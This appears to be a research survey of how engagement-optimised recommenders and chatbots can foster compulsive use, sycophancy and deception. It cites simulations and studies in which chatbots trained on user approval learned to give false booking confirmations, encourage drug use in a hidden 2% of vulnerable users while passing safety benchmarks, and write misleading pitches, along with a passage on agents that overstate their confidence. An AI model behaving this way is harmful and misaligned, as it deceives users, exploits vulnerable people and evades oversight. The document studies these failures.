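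This simulated user moves along a row of states. A healthy activity at one end gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated. A drug at the other end gives an immediate reward of 10 but leads into an area of after-effects, with a penalty of 1.2 for nearly every step and 4 for leaving. From most places in this area, attempts to leave almost always fail.

The optimal values that Fiore and colleagues published imply that, when someone is standing next to the drug, a planner with perfect knowledge would value taking it at 10 − 0.9 × 10.11 = 0.90, where 0.9 is the discount factor and 10.11 is the expected loss from what follows. It would value turning back towards the healthy activity at 1.53. The habit learner moves each score 5% of the way towards the latest result. If the person has taken the drug five times, the later losses haven't yet affected the score for taking it, and the habit score for turning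 back is zero, then the habit score for taking the drug is 10 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 2.26.

| | Take the drug | Turn back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's value | 0.90 | 1.53 | |
| Habit's value | 2.26 | 0 | |
| Combined, β = 0.9 | 1.04 | **1.38** | Turns back |
| Combined, β = 0.2 | **1.99** | 0.31 | Takes the drug |

With these numbers, the choice switches at a β of about 0.78.

### Why planning isn't a reliable defence

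The example assumes a perfect planner, but the one in Fiore and colleagues' simulation uses only past experience and stops after 50 updates to its estimates at each step. Until it has learned the drug's after-effects, it may value the drug at close to 10, in which case even the person with β = 0.9 takes it.

Planning alone gave little protection. In the phase when the drug first became available, 60.3% of pure habit learners chose it more often than the healthy reward, as did 51.6% of pure planners. The lowest share, 30.1%, was among agents that combined the two systems (β = 0.4). Fiore and colleagues suggest that a mixture is safer because the two systems tend to fail for different reasons.

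Pure planners and pure habit learners also responded differently to treatment. A simulated treatment that targeted habits reduced drug-taking across a fairly wide range of simulated users, while one that targeted planning did little except for the pure planners. A platform that records only how much someone uses it might have trouble telling which kind of help they need.

Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019), in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, used the same learner and the same rewards, but the tempting state now stood for something like gambling, with no chemical effect on the brain. Compulsive behaviour still appeared. In groups of 900 simulated people, nearly everyone either got hooked in fewer than 100 steps or settled into a stable healthy routine in fewer than 300. Ognibene and colleagues trace the split to a few chance choices at the start. Someone who finds the tempting state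 early explores the alternatives less, and so learns less about them.

Pure habit learners usually found the better routine eventually, but those that had developed compulsive use took around 100,000 to 200,000 steps to do so.

More planning helped only if the agent did enough of it. A full calculation for this small world takes about 5,000 updates. With 50 updates per step, the share of simulated people who were hooked rose from about half after 1,000 steps to up to 90% after 10,000. With 500 updates per step, it fell from up to 20% at first to none by step 10,000.

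Simulated users who had longer to learn the healthy routine before the temptation appeared were much less likely to become compulsive. But when the researchers moved the healthy reward to a new place after 2,500 steps, a significant share of users with settled healthy routines became compulsive. Losing a job or moving to a new city might have a similar effect on real people, since either can remove the rewards their routines depended on.

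The simulated gamblers care about later harm but haven't managed to learn or calculate it, which makes their behaviour different from impatience. As Ognibene and colleagues point out, a person who gave little weight to the future would be doing the best thing by their own standard and wouldn't feel unable to stop. Shirali's short-sighted users, who accept every tempting item, are impatient in this sense.

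### How well the model describes people

Some human evidence supports the combination of habit and planning. In *Reduced model-based decision-making in gambling disorder*, 49 problem gamblers and 33 healthy participants made two-step choices designed to separate habit from planning. The gamblers relied less on planning, particularly after a choice that won nothing. *Disorders of compulsivity* reports a bias towards model-free learning in people with binge eating, methamphetamine use or obsessive-compulsive disorder. These comparisons can't establish whether weak planning leads to compulsive behaviour or results from it.

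The closest evidence from social media is *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, which found that a mixture of reward learning and habit explained the posting of 2,696 Twitter users. The study included a preregistered replication. But its model of posting may not explain why people can't stop scrolling through a feed.

A more basic objection is that the "habit" half of the formula may not represent habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that model-free learning depends entirely on reward, while a real habit continues whatever the outcome. A remedy tested on such users could therefore look better in simulation than in practice, because simulated users eventually stop opening an app that is no longer rewarding, while people with a real habit may keep opening it.

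Kato, Shimomura and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of behavioral addictions*, describe another kind of simulated gambler, which treats winning and losing as two separate situations. Losses then don't reduce the value the gambler attaches to the winning situation, so it keeps gambling. Kato and colleagues note that researchers had not yet run experiments designed to test the mechanisms in these models directly.

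### Adding a recommender that learns

The 2018 and 2019 simulations did not include a recommender. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) added one in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. Their Milan-based team includes Ognibene, so the study continues the same line of work and is not an independent check on it.

The user is again a mixture of habit and planning, and can pursue well-being, wait or use social media. These choices move the user among several groups of states:

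- *Healthy* states represent physical and psychological well-being.
- *Neutral* states have no immediate effect on the user.
- *Recommender* states represent brief or prolonged use of social media.
- *After-effect* states contain the negative consequences of excessive use.
- *Balanced* states allow short visits with limited penalties.

Each brief use has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, so only one user in eight would make three brief visits without any of them becoming prolonged. Users can still stop prolonged use before it harms them.

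The recommender is a bandit, so it doesn't plan. It chooses among four items and keeps a running score v for each, which it updates after a reward r:

$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,(r-v)$$

The learning rate η determines how much weight recent results get. A module called PutIn receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. A second module, PutOut, receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use.

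Livella and colleagues compared three recommenders. The engagement-maximising baseline has two PutIn modules. The PutIn–PutOut version has one PutIn module and one PutOut module. The paired-training version has the same pair but updates both modules at every interaction, so each can learn from feedback on the other's choices.

They tried these on three populations. Most content is highly addictive for the first and non-addictive for the second, while the third has some of each. For every setting they ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps, then classified the user's behaviour in each stretch of 200 steps:

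- *Healthy* users follow the policy that is best for them in the long run.
- *Addicted* users choose short-term rewards too often.
- *Balanced* users alternate between social media and healthy activities.
- *Uncertain* users have no dominant pattern.

### Which users stay

Under the engagement-maximising baseline, balanced use is rare in the first two populations. Most users who find the content addictive settle into addicted behaviour. Those who mostly don't find it addictive gradually become healthier, but they do so by leaving the platform.

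An engagement maximiser can therefore end up with an audience that is mostly people it is harming. Retention among the remaining users would look excellent, because compulsive users keep coming back. Krueger and colleagues' news service also narrowed its audience, but the users who stayed were predictable rather than compulsive.

The PutIn–PutOut recommender reduces addicted behaviour and makes balanced use more common, but over time many users leave altogether. This is probably because PutOut gets +1 whenever a user avoids content, whether the user is taking a sensible break or has left for good. Saig and Rosenfeld's break schedules avoid this problem because their objective is long-run use.

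Livella and colleagues treat the departures as a threat to the platform's sustainability, but leaving isn't necessarily bad for the users. Someone for whom most content is addictive may be best off leaving, and in this model a user who leaves and spends the time on healthy activities counts as healthy. People who could have used the platform in moderation lose more by leaving.

Slowing down PutIn's learning made balanced use more stable because it gave PutOut time to learn which situations lead to long sessions and to discourage them. A fast PutIn can start promoting a tempting item after a few clicks. With invented learning rates, for example, three acceptances in a row raise an item's score from 0 to 0.875 when η = 0.5, but only to 0.14 when η = 0.05.

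Paired training worked best, making balanced use even more stable and substantially reducing addicted behaviour in all the populations. Livella and colleagues attribute this to correcting an imbalance in how often the modules updated. The recommender remained effective with 16 items instead of four, although some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

They also conclude that the paired version reduces addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement. That would be valuable to a platform, but the paper describes its outcomes in words. It gives no percentages for any of the classes or for engagement, so a reader can't tell whether a platform would keep 99% of its current use or 80%.

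### Where the compulsion comes from

Livella and colleagues' baseline scores each item only by whether users accept it, so unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's political recommender, it can't trade an early loss for a later gain. Its simulated users still develop compulsive use. They readily accept whatever is immediately rewarding, so a module that counts acceptances promotes it, and the users' own learning turns repeated visits into a habit. Shortening the agent's horizon wouldn't help, because the agent is already myopic.

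It is harder to say how much of the compulsion the recommender causes. In the earlier simulations, an average of 43% of people became addicted with no recommender. Livella and colleagues compare their design with an engagement maximiser but don't report a neutral baseline, such as random recommendations. Their results support the claim that one recommender is safer than the other, but don't establish that maximising engagement makes users more compulsive than a feed that doesn't learn would.

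The designers also built the harm into the simulation. They specified that prolonged use has after-effects, and they made the first population easier to hook by making its content more addictive. This is a reasonable way to test a remedy, since the test needs a harm to reduce. It provides no evidence about how many real users are like the first population, or whether long sessions harm them.

"Addicted" is also a technical label for a simulated user who departs from the best long-run policy in a particular way, and Livella and colleagues say that their categories aren't clinical diagnoses. By this definition, a user could be addicted for a few hundred steps and healthy for the next few hundred. Pure habit learners in the 2019 simulation often needed more than 100,000 steps to recover, so some of the addicted behaviour at the end of a 100,000-step run could be a long phase rather than a permanent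 state. The simulated worlds differ, though, so the numbers don't transfer directly.

PutOut's reward would also cause problems on a real platform. Penalising prolonged use makes sense in the simulation, where harm comes from prolonged use. On a real platform, PutOut would discourage feeds A and B from the two-system model equally, because their sessions are the same length, even though feed B leaves its users better off.

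### Testing remedies against a feed that adapts

*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, which found addiction patterns in data from short-video users, also tested a remedy on simulated viewers. The study reordered the output of a standard ranking model with two algorithms that promote variety. The peak of addictive behaviour moved from 6.7 minutes to around 2.3 minutes, and the study's measure of the degree of addiction went from positive to negative.

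These large changes suggest that a platform might reduce compulsive viewing without a module that tells people to stop. They can't be compared directly with Livella and colleagues' results, because the two studies define addiction differently. The researchers also leave the long-term trade-off between variety and engagement for future work, so it is unknown how much engagement a platform might lose.

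Any remedy on a live platform also has to work alongside a recommender that keeps learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports field evidence from a platform that changed its content to encourage healthier use. The results, however, were consistent with the recommender learning from users' responses and becoming more engaging, which the paper calls an "algorithmic nudge reversal". The study didn't measure well-being, so the extra engagement may have been good for some users.

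A stopping module could produce the same kind of reversal. Each time PutOut discourages a user, the user's response gives the engagement module new information about what the user will accept. Livella and colleagues' finding that a slower PutIn works better fits this concern, but paired training increases the feedback shared between the modules. An engagement module has little left to discover about a user when there are 16 items, but on a platform with millions of videos it could keep finding new ones that bring people back, and PutOut would have to learn about each one.

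## Chatbots trained on users' approval or attention

A video platform can only recommend clips that somebody has made, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each reader. The state is the conversation so far and anything the system has stored about the user. The action is the next reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 fragments, so an agent can't learn a separate score for each one. Training therefore starts from a language model that already writes plausible replies. The developer samples some of its replies, checks which ones earn reward, and adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely.

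Free text gives a chatbot more information about users, and more possible actions, than a catalogue gives a recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender took about a quarter of each episode to infer a user's politics from clicks, whereas chatbot users often state in their first message what they believe, fear or hope to hear. A chatbot also makes claims, including about what it has just done, that the user may be unable to check.

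The reward may be a thumbs-up, another message from the user, or an audience's choice between two texts. These signals usually arrive before anyone has acted on the reply, so they reflect how good it seemed at the time. This matters little for a spreadsheet formula, which the user can try at once, but more for advice on whether to leave a job, which they may not be able to judge for months.

*Reward hacking* is earning reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to *social reward hacking*, in which an AI system uses social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, earning short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation,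 a more personal disclosure or a better rating. Their examples include excessive flattery and Replika companion chatbots that discouraged users from deleting the app.

Social reward hacking overlaps with user tampering, but it can increase the system's reward within a single reply. Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when neither the user nor the system intends it, because people are better at guarding against an obvious adversary. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. By their definition, evidence of social reward hacking must show harm to the user as well as a rise in approval, and few of the studies below measure both.

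### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app in which chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. The company started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made its replies bland. It then trained a smaller model to predict how a user would respond to a given reply. The labels came from the app's records of whether the user sent another message and whether they pressed the button for a different reply. In use, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

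The researchers tested three versions of the scoring model on new users for 30 days. The table gives the change compared with a chatbot that had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will send another message | **+23.6%** | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | **+30.3%** |

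Selecting replies that kept the conversation going produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. A user who asks for a different reply is mildly dissatisfied, and avoiding such requests did more to bring people back. These results show in real users the difference between session length and return visits that the two-system model describes. But the company didn't measure whether returning users were better off, and an app that offers artificial friends is likely to attract some of the lonely users for whom retention is a poor guide to welfare.

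Explicit approval was less useful. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a scoring model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Models trained to predict at least two or three stars lengthened them by about 9% to 10%, probably because they screened out bad replies.

Choosing among four drafts doesn't change the chatbot, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, and its effect is limited. If a manipulative reply turns up once in 1,000 drafts, users will see it at most about 4 times in 1,000, even if it always gets the highest score. Retraining removes this limit. If the developers trained the chatbot to imitate the winning drafts, then repeated the process, the reply's frequency would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.2%, 23% and, after five rounds, 64%. Irvine and colleagues planned a similar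 loop, in which the company would alternately retrain the chatbot and the scoring model on its latest conversations.

### What repeated training on thumbs-up teaches

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such a loop on simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated these steps until its reward stopped rising:

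1. The current chatbot talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate the replies, and the researchers keep the conversations with especially good or especially bad ratings.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. It can learn from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which suits a company whose users rarely compare two answers to the same question.
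4. The retrained chatbot starts the next round.

The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points in four settings. In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user could give good ratings for bad behaviour.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for a harmful desire, such as returning to drug use | Encourage it |
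| Booking | Asks for a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved acceptably in nearly all of these conversations, though it gave some poor advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

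Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot didn't need a long-term plan. In the booking setting, users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot honestly reported the error, but a false confirmation got a good rating immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get much worse. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

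### Singling out 2% of users

Most people who talk to a chatbot about a drug problem would probably not reward it for encouraging them to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style experiment with two kinds of user, each described in background text at the start of the conversation. Vulnerable users, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated it highly when it encouraged them to use drugs. The others were described as independent and preferred sound advice.

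Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background text distinguished vulnerable users in other ways, without saying outright that they were gullible.

A calculation with invented approval rates shows why training produces this policy and why a company might not notice. In the example, vulnerable users approve of encouragement every time and of sound advice 40% of the time. Other users never approve of encouragement and approve of sound advice 80% of the time.

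| Policy | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 100% | 80% | **80.4%** |

Treating all users alike would protect the vulnerable ones, because encouraging everyone would sharply lower approval. Once the chatbot can tell users apart, it can encourage only the vulnerable ones. Overall approval then rises by 1.2 percentage points, which would look like an ordinary improvement in an A/B test.

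Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original, probably because the benchmark questions don't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but this behaviour came from training on ordinary feedback.

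The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, so a monitor searching it for openly malicious plans would have found few. The written reasoning may not match the process that produced the replies, so it doesn't establish what caused them.

### What safety training and filters achieved

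Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated the problem.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each conversation before training and remove those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried versions with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and problems remained in every approach.

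The filter backfired in the booking setting. The judge recognised false confirmations, so the chatbot stopped making them. But users still gave a bad rating when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to steer them away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. A traveller would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never find out why the chatbot had raised doubts about the weather.

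In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful replies. The chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained, which suggests that it learned the general tendency the feedback rewarded as well as the particular replies.

The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. In the advice setting, trying the harmful thing generally turned out well for the user, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The 2% result makes the reliance on simulated users less of a problem, since the argument holds even if only a small minority of real users would reward the behaviour. The researchers also cite Wen and colleagues, who found with real human evaluators that training on approval could make models better at convincing people that wrong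 answers to factual and coding questions were right. The model in that study had no information about individual evaluators, so it could learn only tricks that work on people in general.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that simulated audiences would choose. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people who each chose one and explained why.

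The researchers used two training methods that are not standard reinforcement learning but still train the model on the audience's choices. The first fine-tunes the model to imitate whichever version of a message the majority chose. The second, called text feedback, does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's explanations, so that it can learn which parts of a message worked.

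GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results of training with text feedback. The middle column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% would be a tie.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
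| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | **5.5%** |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One advertisement described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the article had said at least 78.

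El and Zou call this pattern a bargain, in which a model becomes more competitive by becoming less honest. The evidence for a direct exchange is mixed. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Some of the published comparisons also pair figures from different training runs. The abstract sets a 6.3% gain in sales against a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained by imitation alone and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. With imitation alone, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

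The percentage increases also make some small changes look large. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The increase in Qwen's posts containing disinformation, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

When real people were asked which product description would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Its pitches therefore appealed to people as well as to the simulated audience, at least for product descriptions. The test doesn't show whether the misleading pitches were the ones that persuaded them.

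The readers in this experiment aren't in a conversation with the model, and the people who are harmed may not be the ones who choose. Someone who buys the watch case will find out what it is made of, but a voter who shares a false claim may never learn that it was false, and the election result affects other people too.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

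ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

A weighted sum shows how this can happen. The numbers here are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one does, by 7.2 to 6.8. Neither signal has changed, and a thumbs-down still usually means that something went wrong.

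The checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of automated tests were good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. If training on users' approval had made the model sycophantic, then testing it by users' approval was a poor way to catch the problem.

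OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

This is the clearest public case of approval training going wrong in a deployed chatbot, and the account comes from the company that had the data. It isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Nor did every problem begin with this update. The Star's reprint of the New York Times investigation says that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.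 The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's summary. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases make the possible harm clear, but they can't show how much of it resulted from the way OpenAI trained the model. (A later section covers experiments on people who use sycophantic and companion chatbots.)

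### Training on simulated satisfaction

Ratings from real users are scarce, and collecting them means testing unfinished chatbots on the public. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) use simulated users to rate each reply instead. The researchers, from Google and Georgia Tech, trained the simulator on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before writing the user's next message, the simulator generates a private thought about the chatbot's last reply, a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, and a note on whether the chatbot followed instructions. The researchers then use the score as the reward for training a chatbot over several turns.

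Chatbots trained this way did about as well as those trained with a separate judge model, with less than half the computation. The simulated users also wrote more like real people than a language model that was only told to play a user.

The conversations contained no private thoughts or scores, so another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred them. On conversations kept back for testing, the largest simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's. That is enough for a useful training signal, but many replies could still get higher scores from the simulator than a person would give them.

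A more accurate simulator wouldn't solve the problem of the failed booking. Naous and colleagues deliberately limit the simulated user's private thoughts to what a real user could notice, such as whether the reply followed every part of the request. This makes the simulation more realistic, but a realistic traveller who can't see that the booking has failed will be satisfied with a false confirmation. As the simulator improves, its score matches users' satisfaction more closely, including when they are satisfied for the wrong reasons.

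### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. Several studies from 2026 test this by examining open models at each stage of training. *Pre-training* teaches a model to predict text, *supervised tuning* teaches it to imitate example answers, and *preference training* makes it favour the kinds of answer that raters preferred in comparisons.

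Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three sycophancy tests to three families of models. In all nine combinations, the score after supervised tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of how far a model protects the user's self-image, the large increase came before preference training. SmolLM3, for instance, rose from 41% after pre-training to 77% after supervised tuning, then fell slightly. The researchers also found that the most sycophantic datasets were among those that supplied example answers for supervised tuning.

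Later training still mattered in some cases. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% in its final version. The stage in between rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so human approval doesn't seem to explain that increase either.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they are studying two different behaviours. *Deference* means giving weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pre-trained model they tested already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. *Capitulation* means dropping an answer when the user objects to it. Pre-trained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected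 without giving a reason, while every model with later training dropped them more often.

Counting changed answers can hide this difference. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts the balance by more than the model's initial lead for that answer. Suppose a claim shifts the balance by 1.5 units. A pre-trained model that favours the right answer by 1 unit will switch, but a later version that favours it by 3 units won't, even though the claim influenced both equally. The count makes the later version look less sycophantic because it was more certain of its initial answer.

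The two studies are not fully consistent. Yang and colleagues' pre-trained models gave up a correct answer 59% to 78% of the time when users pushed back, more often than the finished versions did. The simulated users in that test offered increasingly elaborate arguments and citations, while those in Yao and colleagues' test objected without giving a reason. A model that gives way to a citation may be responding to what looks like evidence. Other recent work has also had mixed results. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which small pre-trained models abandoned about half their answers after a simple challenge, and another in which capitulation grew mainly during preference training.

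The preferences themselves are a weaker influence than the usual explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared winning and losing answers in three large collections of human judgements. The share of comparisons in which the winner was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and people often favoured agreement when the user was right. When users made unsound moral claims or gave a one-sided account of a personal conflict, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, but −2.3 in a collection designed to represent people from five countries.

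Of these, Chatbot Arena is the most like a thumbs-up button, which suggests that ratings from ordinary users may encourage more flattery than carefully collected judgements do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that training with an automated judge told to value qualities such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with a judge told to play them down. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised it by 7 points on average across 14 models. OpenAI likewise reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

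Together, these studies make it unlikely that preference training creates sycophancy in models that had none. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a company keeps training on its own users' reactions, because the open models learned from fixed datasets, while Williams and colleagues' chatbot got new feedback on its own replies in every round. Sycophantic replies may come from earlier stages of training and then become more common when users reward them. In the example of repeated selection from four drafts, making the manipulative reply ten times rarer at the start would delay its spread by fewer than two rounds. Cleaner data is therefore useful, but it wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy if the reward continued to favour flattery.

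### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose changing the reward. They want every provider to offer at least one widely available opt-in mode that is trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would remain for work such as coding and summarising, where users can usually judge the result at once. In the new mode, users would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks problems through with them, or challenges them as a coach. The chatbot would have to explain its disagreements briefly, and users could always overrule it.

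The main technical difficulty is connecting a distant outcome to particular replies. If someone exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot in a month and then reports how much they regret a decision, the developer has one number to divide among 300 replies and everything else that happened that month. Anderson and colleagues describe three possible training signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's point of view.
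- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as reward.
- Follow people over time and compare whole conversations by their outcomes.

The first two are again substitutes for welfare, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. A prediction model might overestimate the benefits of a manipulative chatbot, as Carroll and Dragan's team found with their learned model of recommender users. The third is closer to welfare itself, but it requires people to answer questions days or weeks later, and those who have stopped using the chatbot may not reply.

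One of the paper's examples is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone they are dating. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeated over several weeks, it can keep the person from facing the other person's lack of interest. Rating replies one at a time would not reveal this problem, but comparing whole conversations might.

The proposal also requires sensitive information about people's lives, and someone has to decide what counts as doing well. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little information as possible, and that providers should publish what each mode is trained for. They argue that current chatbots already affect people's lives while nobody checks the results. They accept that a voluntary mode can still be paternalistic, since its name and default settings influence what people choose.

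An opt-in mode will mainly reach people who have already noticed that flattery isn't helping and want a coach to challenge them. The vulnerable users in the therapy-style experiment would probably stay with the chatbot that agreed with them. Providers have a reason to keep the mode opt-in if it leads to fewer conversations. Making it the default for personal advice would reach more people, but would give up much of the user choice that Anderson and colleagues rely on to answer the charge of paternalism.

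People asked later may also approve of the outcome because the system has changed their views, just as Bob was content once the feed had converted him. If a chatbot talks someone into cutting off a friend, that person may report a month later that they have no regrets.

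## Agents rewarded for being chosen or relied on

Some agents earn their reward when a person decides to use them. A coding assistant may earn a fee when someone hands it a task, and a website gains readers when a search assistant picks it as a source. The agent often also supplies the information behind that decision, such as how confident it is or what it can do. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. An agent rewarded for each acceptance has a reason to maximise acceptance.

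### Overstating confidence to win a task

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who faces two tasks in a row. Doing a task alone always works and leaves the user 0.50 better off. To delegate it to an agent, the user pays a fee of 0.10, and a success is worth 1. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so delegating is worth 0.75 on average for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one. The user should delegate only the easy tasks, but only the agent knows which tasks are easy. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides.

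An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one sends whichever report should bring in the most fees. Agents also differ in ability, with an able agent finding 80% of tasks easy and a less able one 20%. The user starts with beliefs about how common honest and able agents are, and updates them after each report. The user has to delegate a task to find out whether the agent would succeed, and owes the fee even if it fails.

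Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. If the user expected every agent to be honest, a failure after a high-confidence report would look like bad luck. A bluff would then earn the fee without hurting the agent's reputation, so strategic agents would start bluffing.

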